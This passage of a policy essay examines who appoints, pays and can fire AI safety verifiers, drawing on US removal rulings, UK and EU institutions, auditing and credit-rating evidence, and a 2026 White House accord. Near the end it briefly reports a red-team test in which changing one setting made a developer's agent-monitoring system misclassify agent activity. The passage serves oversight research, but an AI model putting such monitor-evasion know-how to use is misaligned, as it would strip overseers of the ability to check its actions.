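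Members of Congress can ask questions, as they did in August about the missing reports. They can also subpoena officials or attach conditions to the unit's money, but only if the majority party wants to. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told AP that putting intelligence and defence officials in charge presents model safety as a matter for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed report on broken safeguards would help attackers. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether a finding was withheld because it was sensitive or because officials wanted to bury it.

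A statute would help with some of this. In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would put the unit into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By mid-September, none of the AI bills the committee had cleared over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

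The administration hasn't said how it will monitor the September accord. On December 3 the companies agreed that each "will aim" to have an independent committee of its own board review compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The committee members would be company directors, who answer to shareholders.

### The president's power to fire

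For most of the last century, when Congress wanted to keep a regulator at some distance from the White House, it usually created a commission of several members from both parties, gave them long, staggered terms, and let the president remove them only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court approved this for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*.

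Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to remove anyone who uses it on his behalf. He held that the FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, punishes companies through its own hearings, and sues them in federal court. Under this broad test, an agency uses executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

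Roberts made a democratic argument as well as a historical one. He argued that voters know whom to blame when an official controlled by the president does badly, but have no one to punish if nobody can remove the official. He added that an agency protected from the president is still subject to politics because it tends to become more dependent on Congress, citing a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the three dissenters.

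This is a serious argument, and it fits an agency that fines companies or writes rules, because the public can see its fines and rules. It fits a verifier less well. A verifier produces information that voters would use to judge the government, and a president who fires its head before it publishes keeps that information from them. Voters also get only one vote every four years on everything a president does, and few will base it on the firing of a verifier's head.

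In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor listed other agencies that the ruling exposes, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). The nuclear commission is probably the closest federal model for a body that would license dangerous AI systems.

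Suppose Congress now created a five-member AI commission that could test models, write standards and fine developers. If the commission found that a model's safeguards failed in long conversations and ordered the developer to delay the release, a president who was counting on the company's support could immediately fire the commissioners for disagreeing with him. He could also fire commissioners who had approved the model after a careless test. A law protecting commissioners from being fired for disagreeing with the president would very probably be invalid, because their powers would match the FTC's.

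Most federal proposals don't depend on such protection, because they rely on officials the president can already fire. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would make the NSA the verifier. Developers would have to give it access before release, and could generally release a model only after following its recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the government missed its deadline of 30 days, or 60 with an extension, the developer could go ahead. This would protect companies from delay, but a president who wanted a model released could tell the NSA to miss the deadline.

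### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court ruled the other way on the Federal Reserve. Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. In *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to let her stay while she challenged her removal. It upheld the law that lets the president remove governors only "for cause", and ruled that Trump had to give Cook notice and a chance to respond first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The Court has not decided whether the allegations are true or would justify removal.

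The majority based the exception on history. The First Congress created a national bank whose directors the president did not control, and the Court saw the Federal Reserve as its descendant. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, under the resulting standard the cause for removal must imply that the governor is unfit for the post, and cannot be an excuse to find a "more congenial" replacement. The governor must also get some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond, and a deadline.

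Those are good rules for removing a verifier, because they would let a government dismiss a director who had faked test results but not one who had embarrassed a minister. However, an AI commission has no predecessor from the 1790s, and the Federal Reserve is the only exception the Court has recognised since *Slaughter*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. The tension matters for AI because the practical case for the exception, that political interference ruins public trust in certain technical judgements, applies to safety testing almost as well as to interest rates, while the historical case does not apply at all.

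### What Congress could still build

*Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) concerned a body that checks auditors. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s and called it a private corporation, but both sides in the case accepted that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes. The SEC could remove the board's members only for serious misconduct, and the Court assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. The Court struck down this double protection but left the board in place, with the SEC free to remove its members at will.

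*Slaughter* did not decide whether Congress can still give lower-ranking officials a single layer of protection from removal. The head of a testing unit inside a department would probably be an "inferior officer", an official who works under someone the president appoints. Older cases let Congress restrict a department head's power to remove some inferior officers. Congress could therefore try a law under which the Commerce Secretary could dismiss CAISSI's director only for stated reasons, but lawyers would challenge it, and the president could still fire the Secretary.

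Procedural rules are legally safer than job protection. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned the general procedural rules that Congress sets for agencies. It also mentions Senate confirmation, quorums (the minimum number of members needed for a valid decision) and supermajority votes. Quorum and supermajority rules can backfire. A president can fire enough members to leave a commission without a quorum, as happened to the National Labor Relations Board for most of 2025, and a verification commission in that position could not report a failed safeguard.

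A publication deadline would probably do more good. Congress could receive a notice like the one the Great American AI Act provides for state attorneys general. A law could require a federal verifier to send each finding to the relevant committees within, say, ten days, and members could ask a new director why a finding had changed. An administration might object on national security grounds, so the law would need both a classified and a public way to report findings.

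Congress could also put the verifier in its own branch, as it did with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending. *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) limits the powers such a body can have. A 1985 deficit law had let GAO's head, the Comptroller General, calculate budget cuts that the president then had to carry out. Only Congress could remove the Comptroller General, and it could do so without impeachment. The Court held that Congress could not give executive power to an officer it could remove this way. GAO could still report on spending but could not decide the cuts.

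*Slaughter* left room for such bodies. Roberts wrote that not every office Congress creates comes with executive power, and he cited an earlier distinction between suing in court and powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can assist Congress in making laws. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) suggests the passage may cover "Legislative Branch agencies", although Roberts does not use that phrase there. Courts may clarify the question in a pending case brought by the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, who is challenging her removal. The Supreme Court has let her stay in office in the meantime, without ruling on the merits. Her office belongs to the Library of Congress, which Congress treats as part of its own branch.

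A congressional verifier could therefore probably test models that developers submit voluntarily, publish the results and testify about them. It could not halt a release or fine anybody. It is unclear whether it could compel a company to hand over test records. Such a demand looks investigative, which suggests Congress could make it, but it also acts directly on a private party, which is how the Court described executive power. A cautious design would have a committee issue the subpoena and the verifier review the records.

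### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute has more money than CAISI but no more legal protection. The government created it in November 2023 inside its technology department, without a statute. According to the policy paper that launched it, the institute was not a regulator and would not use its evaluations to declare any system "safe". Developers give it access voluntarily.

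The UK's AI Security Institute answers to the Secretary of State for technology, who answers to Parliament, and a House of Commons committee can summon both. This short chain of accountability also makes the institute easy for ministers to redirect. In February 2025 they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and announced in a press release that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change may have been a sensible way to concentrate a small staff on grave dangers, but it also removed a possible verifier for people whom an unfair system had turned down for a job. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State, had promised a law that would make developers' testing agreements binding and move the institute to arm's length from ministers. No such bill had appeared by the end of 2025.

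The EU's AI Office, which the European Commission created in January 2024, has legal power that the other two lack. The Commission can demand documents, restrict a general-purpose model or order its withdrawal, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission also promotes European AI, and its decision creating the Office gave the Office that job too.

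Voters have only indirect influence over the AI Office. Citizens elect the European Parliament, which approves the Commission and can dismiss the entire Commission, but only by a two-thirds majority. Parliament can't remove the head of the AI Office for a bad evaluation. In practice, its members can question the responsible commissioner and delay funding.

The AI Act partly makes up for this with a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. The Commission chooses them, but they may not take instructions from anyone and must be independent of developers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The Commission may then investigate after informing a board of national representatives, but it is not required to investigate.

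In the hypothetical case, a panel member who had read about safeguards failing in long conversations could have pressed for an alert before the attack. If the Commission had ignored it, there would be a record of who knew. Neither CAISSI nor the British institute has an outside group with a legal right to issue such an alert. However, the panel's experts serve renewable two-year terms, so a Commission that disliked alerts could replace them with experts less likely to issue them.

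### Auditors who cannot give orders

National audit offices have stayed independent of the executive for much longer than any AI body has existed, by reporting to legislatures and giving up most enforcement powers. Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General, who runs the National Audit Office, serves a single ten-year term, so cannot seek reappointment, and can be removed only by a vote of both Houses of Parliament. A group of MPs, rather than the Treasury, examines the office's budget. The office publishes reports on government spending, and the Commons Public Accounts Committee then questions the senior civil servants responsible.

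Any consequences come from ministers or voters rather than the auditor, a division that Bovens's definition of accountability allows. An auditor that cannot punish is less threatening, which partly explains why governments tolerate its independence.

Legislatures can also put pressure on an auditor. In 2025, while GAO was finding that the Trump administration had unlawfully withheld money, Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting GAO's budget by nearly half. Congress eventually kept GAO's funding flat.

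Fiscal watchdogs, which check a government's economic forecasts, show how governments can weaken or bypass their own verifiers. Hungary's government stripped its Fiscal Council of nearly all its money and staff in 2010 after the council criticised its budget. In September 2022, Britain's chancellor bypassed the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) by announcing large tax cuts without asking it for a forecast. Investors sold government bonds, and the Bank of England intervened. Parliament has since required the OBR to report on any major fiscal package, even if the chancellor does not ask. An AI law could copy this rule by requiring a test whenever a release is planned, even if no minister requests one.

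The OBR also shows how a watchdog can be held to account for its procedures without political interference in its findings. In November 2025 it accidentally put its budget forecast online before the chancellor's speech. Its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned within a week over the procedural failure, and no politician changed the forecast.

An auditor with protected tenure may still lack access to evidence. In 2013 Michigan began using an automated system to detect fraud in unemployment claims. Over about two years it accused roughly 40,000 people, many of whom faced penalties of four times the disputed benefits. The state later reviewed 22,427 cases that the system had decided without human involvement and found that 93% of the people had not committed fraud. The state auditor examined the system, but a private vendor's control of the data impeded the audit.

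That auditor had a constitutional office and strong legal grounds to investigate. An audit office's powers normally apply to public agencies and may not cover their contractors. Access is harder still with AI, because the developer holds the model, the records of its behaviour and most of the expertise needed to interpret them. A legislature that wanted its auditor to check an agency's chatbot would have to write the auditor's right of access into the agency's purchase contract before anything went wrong.

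### Inspectors without voters

An international inspectorate would need governments to give it access. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which since 1957 has checked that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, appoints the director general with the approval of a conference of all members, which also approves the budget. The staff may not take instructions from any government. The agency cannot impose penalties. If the Board finds that a country has broken its commitments, it reports the matter to the UN Security Council.

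Governments have sometimes ignored IAEA findings that were correct. In March 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded within two weeks, and later searches confirmed his finding. In 2005 the American government tried to deny him a third term, but the IAEA answers to many governments, and he stayed because too few other members agreed to remove him.

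José Bustani ran the international inspectorate for chemical weapons, and the United States, its largest funder, wanted him removed. In April 2002 a special meeting of member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get the job back.

Inspected states can also interfere with inspections. A country can refuse particular inspectors, as Iran did in 2023 with several of the International Atomic Energy Agency's most experienced people. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily. An AI inspectorate could easily face the same problem, because most leading developers are in the United States and China, and those governments would have the most to hide and the least need to agree to inspections.

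Voters do not elect inspectorates. If the safeguards in the hypothetical case had passed an international inspection, a patient at the hospital could complain to a member of parliament, who could question the foreign minister. The minister could instruct a diplomat, who would have one of the board's 35 votes if the country held a seat that year. The complaint would weaken at each step. Governments that hold no free elections would also vote, and a small country's vote would count as much as India's.

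National parliaments could shorten the chain a little by questioning their delegates before and after important votes, and the inspectorate could publish enough for them to ask good questions. The inspectorate would have no electorate, but a patient in Kenya already has no vote over CAISSI, the British institute or the AI Office, although a model that any of them examined could be used against a hospital in Nairobi. One vote in an international body would represent Kenyans poorly, but it would be more than they have now.

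## Who chooses and pays the verifier

Developers have far more influence over verification than any voter, because they usually decide who tests their models. According to Kalkar and colleagues, developers currently either invite evaluators in or commission and pay them. NPR describes evaluators as working within a "lopsided power dynamic".

A government agency can have stronger formal powers over a verifier than a developer has, and still have less influence from day to day. California's Government Operations Agency will receive one report a year from each IVO, and officials will need grounds and evidence to remove one. A developer can drop a verifier without giving a reason by letting its contract run out. A verifier with two large clients will worry about losing those contracts long before it worries about losing its licence. This can affect the work even if nobody lies. In the hypothetical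 case, the verifier might have asked for six weeks, heard that a rival had offered to finish in three, and cut the long conversations to save time.

### Shopping for a pass

Suppose a developer's safeguards are bad and there are five licensed verifiers, each of which would wrongly pass them with probability 0.1. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five correctly fail the system is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The chance that at least one passes it is

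1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

If each of five verifiers catches bad systems 90% of the time, a developer that can try them one after another and publish only the pass has a 41% chance of getting a bad system approved. With two verifiers the chance would be 19%, and with ten it would be 65%. The competition that Hadfield and Clark want among private regulators makes this worse unless somebody stops developers from shopping for a pass.

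The hospital is worse off too. Suppose half of all systems are bad, and each verifier passes 90% of good systems and 10% of bad ones. If each developer gets one verifier at random, 10% of the systems that pass are bad. If every developer can try all five verifiers until one passes its system, nearly every good system eventually passes, along with 41% of the bad ones, and about 29% of the systems that pass are bad. A pass is then much weaker evidence that a system is good, even though the testing hasn't changed.

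The calculation assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent. If all five use the same benchmark and it has a blind spot, they will make the same mistake, and the developer gains nothing by trying a second one. Verifiers that all tested only short conversations would have passed the hypothetical model, so its developer would not have needed to shop around. On the other hand, developers do not choose at random, and one that has heard which verifier is lenient can go to that verifier first.

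An inexpensive remedy is to make verifiers disclose every engagement, including those the developer abandons. On the numbers above, four failures followed by a pass are 729 times as likely for a bad system as for a good one, so a buyer who saw the whole sequence would have little reason to trust the pass. The European Union already makes credit rating agencies disclose what clients submit to them for preliminary ratings. SB 813's annual reports would not reveal such a sequence, since IVOs do not have to list their findings.

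### What happened when the client paid

Before 2008, banks that sold securities backed by home loans chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. Kalkar and colleagues recount how a bank that could not get a AAA rating, the highest grade, from one agency would go to another. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that one agency, Moody's, rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities AAA between 2000 and 2007. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of those it had rated AAA in 2006.

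The collapse in house prices could explain much of that, so it is more useful to look for the effect of payment itself. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared ratings of roughly 800 corporate bonds from the 1970s that both Moody's and Standard & Poor's had rated. Moody's was already charging the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. Moody's gave higher ratings on average until Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, after which Standard & Poor's ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The rise came in bonds with larger expected fees or weaker credit, where an agency had the most to gain from rating generously.

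Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA-rated complex securities from before the crisis defaulted more often when both big agencies had rated them than when only one had, even though a second independent approval should have been reassuring. Shopping alone cannot explain this. An agency tended to adjust its own results upwards when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. The 41% figure may therefore be too low, because it treats each verifier's error rate as fixed, and competition for clients can raise that rate.

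The most direct evidence on auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants, run with the state regulator. For a randomly chosen half, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy.

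Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, its results don't separate the effect of the central pool from that of the repeat measurements. Repeat measurements would also be harder to do for AI, because two competent teams can disagree about whether a safeguard failed, whereas a technician can return to a chimney the following week and measure its emissions again.

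Research on company auditors is more mixed. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore gave 139 professional auditors five ambiguous cases. Those who imagined the company had hired them were on average 30% more likely to accept its accounts than those who imagined working for an outside investor. No money changed hands, which suggests that sympathy for a client can bias a judgement without any corruption. In *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000), Lennox estimated what report British companies would have received if they had made the opposite decision about changing auditors, and concluded that companies did succeed in shopping for favourable opinions.

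*Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that, among financially distressed American companies, auditors that earned more from selling other services to a client were no less likely to warn that it might fail. This is likely because accounting firms have reputations to protect and can expect lawsuits if they stay silent. AI verifiers have had little time to build reputations, and there is no established case law on what they would owe for a careless test.

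### The White House accord

Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. According to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

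The accord calls for four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
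4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

Each company picks its own auditor, and the fourth layer sends the auditor's report to the company's directors. None of the layers sends it to a public body. According to Stan, the companies gave themselves until January 31, after the deadline for hiring auditors, to set minimum standards for the controls. So an auditor will agree to assess a company's controls up to a month before the company has settled what they must achieve.

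Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no direct legal force. Its text says it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. Breaking the promise could still have consequences, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Regulators or private parties could claim that a signatory had deceived the public, and the SEC could act if a listed company had materially misled investors. Courts and insurers might also come to treat the four layers as normal care, even for companies that never signed.

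These remedies would work best against a company that hired no auditor. They would do little about a company that hired a weak one, because the accord does not specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. This is Avani Desai's central complaint in *Schellman CEO* (2026). Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter entry rules, but the complaint is correct. Another auditor's commentary for Federal News Network, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), points out that a credible market also protects careful auditors from cheaper, careless competitors.

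### The committee of ten

At the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. He did not say who they would be or what they could do.

On October 4 he announced the Super Intelligence Force instead, or perhaps as well. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names four leaders, all government officials: Jay Clayton, its chair; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. After its first meeting, the force commissioned the president's science advisers to write a report on AI risks (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

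Nobody appears to have said publicly whether the force replaced the committee, and no list of ten members had appeared by early December. The force has at least obtained dates from the companies, which the accord lacked. But the administration has not claimed that the force can reject a company's choice of auditor. Ferguson's position is also awkward, because he chairs the FTC, the agency most likely to bring a deception case against a signatory, and now helps run the body that negotiates with the signatories.

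Supporters have practical reasons for accepting this arrangement. House Speaker Mike Johnson called the accord a "statement of principles" that sets expectations (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Trump argued that the companies would police one another because their businesses were at stake if something went wrong. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told NEPM that the accord balances regulation against the freedom to innovate, including in safety. The accord also arrived within weeks of the incidents that prompted it, while Congress has not passed any law.

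Mutual policing is the weakest of these arguments. A company might enjoy exposing a rival's poor audit, but all six gain if no audit is very demanding, and they have agreed to meet regularly to write the standards. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that it was wise to trust self-policing so much after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted strong legal liability and regulation, and a change to the competitive race that pushes developers towards unsafe decisions. NEPM also noted that the companies were already doing, or had already promised, some of what they agreed to.

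### Other ways to appoint and pay

Governments and companies have tried several arrangements that separate the choice of checker, the payment and the findings more clearly than the accord does. All the arrangements in this table exist except the pooled fund and compulsory AI insurance, which are proposals.

| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can cut the money | Public body that checks it |
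|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | The developer | None with power over the audit |
| Pooled fund | A fund administrator | Developers, through compulsory fees | The legislature, or the body that approves the budget | The body that approves the budget |
| US company audits under the PCAOB | Independent directors of the audited company | The company pays its auditor, and listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB | The company can change auditor; the SEC or Congress can shrink the PCAOB | The SEC |
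| UK skilled person review | The financial regulator, or the firm with its approval | The firm under review | The regulator, by ending or not ordering a review | The regulator, which answers to Parliament |
| Meta Oversight Board | Trustees, from candidates the board selects | Meta, through a trust | Meta, by not topping up the trust | None |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, which the developer chooses | The developer, through its premium | The developer, by changing insurer | The insurance regulator |

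### A pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring developers to pay into a common fund in advance, with larger fees for more complex models and heavier workloads. The administrator collecting the fees would operate under the body that licenses verifiers but be governed separately, with no role for developers or verifiers. A publicly accountable body would approve the administrator's budget and fees, and an independent auditor would check its accounts every year and publish the results.

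When a model needed testing, verifiers would bid by submitting test plans. A committee whose members served fixed terms under conflict-of-interest rules would reject technically inadequate bids, then compare the prices of the rest. If several verifiers qualified, it would rotate the work or hold a competition. The developer could object to a verifier that had a documented conflict or lacked a qualification, but could not choose the replacement. The administrator would pay the verifier when it finished collecting data, when it delivered its evidence and when it submitted its report. The administrator would not see the findings, and verifiers would earn nothing extra for a pass or for finding more failures.

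In the shopping example, this would cut a bad system's chance of passing from 41% back to 10%. A protected reserve would also pay for repeat tests and investigations after incidents, and neither the developers nor the original verifier could veto them. After the hospital attack, the reserve could have paid for an investigation into what the first test had missed.

The proposal would reduce the pressure on verifiers to please developers, but they would then need to please the committee, and a committee that favoured one testing method could shut out a firm with a better one. Kalkar and colleagues partly address this by setting aside grants for new entrants and by considering the quality of verifiers' past work when assigning new work. Developers would also keep some leverage over the law. The proposal's model is the fees that American drug companies pay towards the cost of reviewing their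 products, which Congress has to renew every five years after the regulator and the industry negotiate the terms.

The United States nearly adopted a similar system for credit ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's plan to have a board assign rating agencies to new complex securities. The final law told the SEC to study the idea first, and the board was never created. An AI version would raise an extra legal question if the administrator were private. The safest answer would be to let a government agency revise the administrator's fees and assignments, as the FCC can with the nonprofit that runs its telephone subsidy fund.

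### Inspecting auditors whom clients still hire

The PCAOB, the American board that inspects company auditors, took a less drastic approach. Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, but since 2002 the law has given that decision to a committee of independent directors instead of the managers whose accounts are audited. The accord's board committee looks similar, but it receives the auditors' reports without hiring the auditors.

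Compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB, and the SEC approves its budget and appoints its board members. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. In 46% of the audits it reviewed in its 2023 inspections, the firm had signed its opinion without enough evidence. The PCAOB deliberately picks many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but 46% is still worrying two decades after the reform.

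Inspection does seem to improve audits. Some foreign governments refused for years to let the PCAOB inspect local auditors, even those whose clients sold shares in New York. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared these auditors with foreign auditors the board could inspect. The auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Governments did not grant or refuse access at random, so other differences between countries may explain part of the gap.

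An inspected firm can also cheat. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, paid $50 million to settle charges that included using stolen information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. A supervisor that planted hidden weaknesses in AI models, as Kalkar and colleagues suggest, would have to guard its secrets better than the PCAOB did. The board's funding is not entirely safe either. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC, but the provision did not pass the Senate.

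### Reviews on a regulator's orders

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can order a review of a bank or other firm it regulates by an outside expert, called a skilled person. The FCA decides what the review covers. It can appoint the expert itself or approve the firm's choice, and the firm pays either way. A firm cannot avoid a bad result by refusing to pay or by hiring a more lenient expert without the FCA's knowledge.

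Kalkar and colleagues think a regulator could direct an AI developer to pay for a similar review, provided the law defined when it could do so. Such a review would suit the weeks after the hospital attack better than the weeks before release, because officials usually order one when they already suspect a problem.

A company that pays for a report can influence its wording even when a regulator will read it. In 2014 the accounting firm PwC paid $25 million to settle with New York's financial regulator. Under pressure from a Japanese bank, PwC had removed a warning from a report on the bank's dealings with sanctioned countries. An expert whom the regulator appoints directly has less reason to give in to such pressure.

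The FCA answers to Parliament, which can lead to disclosure. In 2018 a House of Commons committee published a skilled person's report on the Royal Bank of Scotland's treatment of struggling small businesses after the FCA had declined to release it in full. Nobody in the American accord has a comparable duty to explain an unpublished audit to legislators.

### Meta's trust

Meta set up the Oversight Board to hear appeals against its decisions about what people may post on its platforms. It initially gave $130 million to a trust and could not take the money back. The trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and trustees on fixed terms must agree before anyone can end one. Meta therefore cannot immediately dismiss a member who rules against it.

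But the trust depends entirely on Meta for new money, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, and Meta also decides what the board may consider. In January 2025 the company ended its American fact-checking programme without first asking the board's opinion. If all the leading developers funded a trust for AI verifiers, it would depend less on any one of them. It would still depend on their goodwill, and no public body would have the power to object if they let its funds run down.

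Kalkar and colleagues also mention the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry. Separate committees oversee the research and review the results, independently of the funders and each other. Each funder has some protection against the other's influence, but a hostile administration could still withdraw the government's share.

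### Making insurers carry the risk

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law & AI republished, accepts the case against developer-paid verifiers but proposes a different solution. It would have the law require developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer would risk its own capital on its judgement of the model.

In such a scheme, lawmakers would set the minimum cover, and a developer would have to find an insurer willing to provide it. The insurer would test the model itself or hire a verifier, then set a premium and perhaps demand better safeguards. If the model caused harm for which the developer was liable, the insurer would pay. Developers could still shop for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would lose money on its mistakes, while a lenient verifier might not. As a precedent, the Hartford Steam Boiler company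 has sold boiler insurance together with inspections since 1866.

Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn from the losses. Suppose an insurer believes that a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion claim, but the true chance is 1%. The expected cost is then $10 million a year instead of $1 million, so the insurer should be charging about $9 million more. Yet the chance of no claim in ten years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so the policy will probably look profitable for a decade. The insurance group AIG made a similar mistake when it sold protection against losses on mortgage securities. It had its own capital at stake and still needed an $85 billion government loan in September 2008.

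In The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, AI policy researcher Anton Leicht raises different objections to private governance in general, in which developers accept private oversight in return for protection from lawsuits. He argues that developers who think their next model will transform the world may not fear a lawsuit years later, and that governments that leave oversight to private bodies will lose the expertise to intervene. Compulsory insurance addresses the first problem better than ordinary liability does, because the premium is due before release, but it does not address the second.

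The hospital might not benefit at all. An insurer cares about harm its client must pay for, so if courts blamed the attackers and not the developer, the insurer would have no reason to test the model in long conversations. The insurer's regulator might not notice, since insurance regulators mainly check that companies can pay claims and treat customers fairly. California voters elect their Insurance Commissioner and could complain to that official, who would have no particular duty to ask how an insurer had tested a model.

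## What verifiers may see, and what the public may learn and challenge

An insurance regulator, legislator, judge or patient who wanted to question a verifier would need to know what it had examined and what the developer had refused to show it. In the hypothetical case, the developer might have refused the verifier's request for records of long conversations. If the verifier's report recorded the refusal, a committee investigating the hospital attack could ask the developer's managers to explain it; otherwise, the committee would probably assume that the verifier had never thought to ask for the records, and would blame the wrong party.

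### What a finding depends on

Charnock and colleagues sort the access that an embedded evaluator needs into infrastructure, staff and documents. Kalkar and colleagues add evidence from the organisations that use a system, which often nobody collects. A well-supported finding might need all of the following:

- the model, in the version that people will use, and for some claims the earlier versions saved during training
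- the systems around the model, such as the software that monitors it and the permissions that limit it
- internal records, including incident logs and the company's own test results
- staff who can explain how the safeguards work in practice
- complaints and usage logs from customers
- enough time and computing power to make use of the rest

METR's first embedded assessment, in March 2026, shows why verifiers need access to more than the model. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so it was much less likely to check what the agent did. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outsider who could only question the model could have missed it.

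The right amount of access also depends on the claim being checked. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated three audits while varying how far the auditor could see into a model, how many questions it could ask and how much computing power it had. When the auditor had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, extra questions and computing power helped more than a deeper look inside. When it had to catch a developer that had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different input, seeing inside was decisive. To detect lies by large language models, the auditor needed some view of their internal workings, but a deeper view added little.

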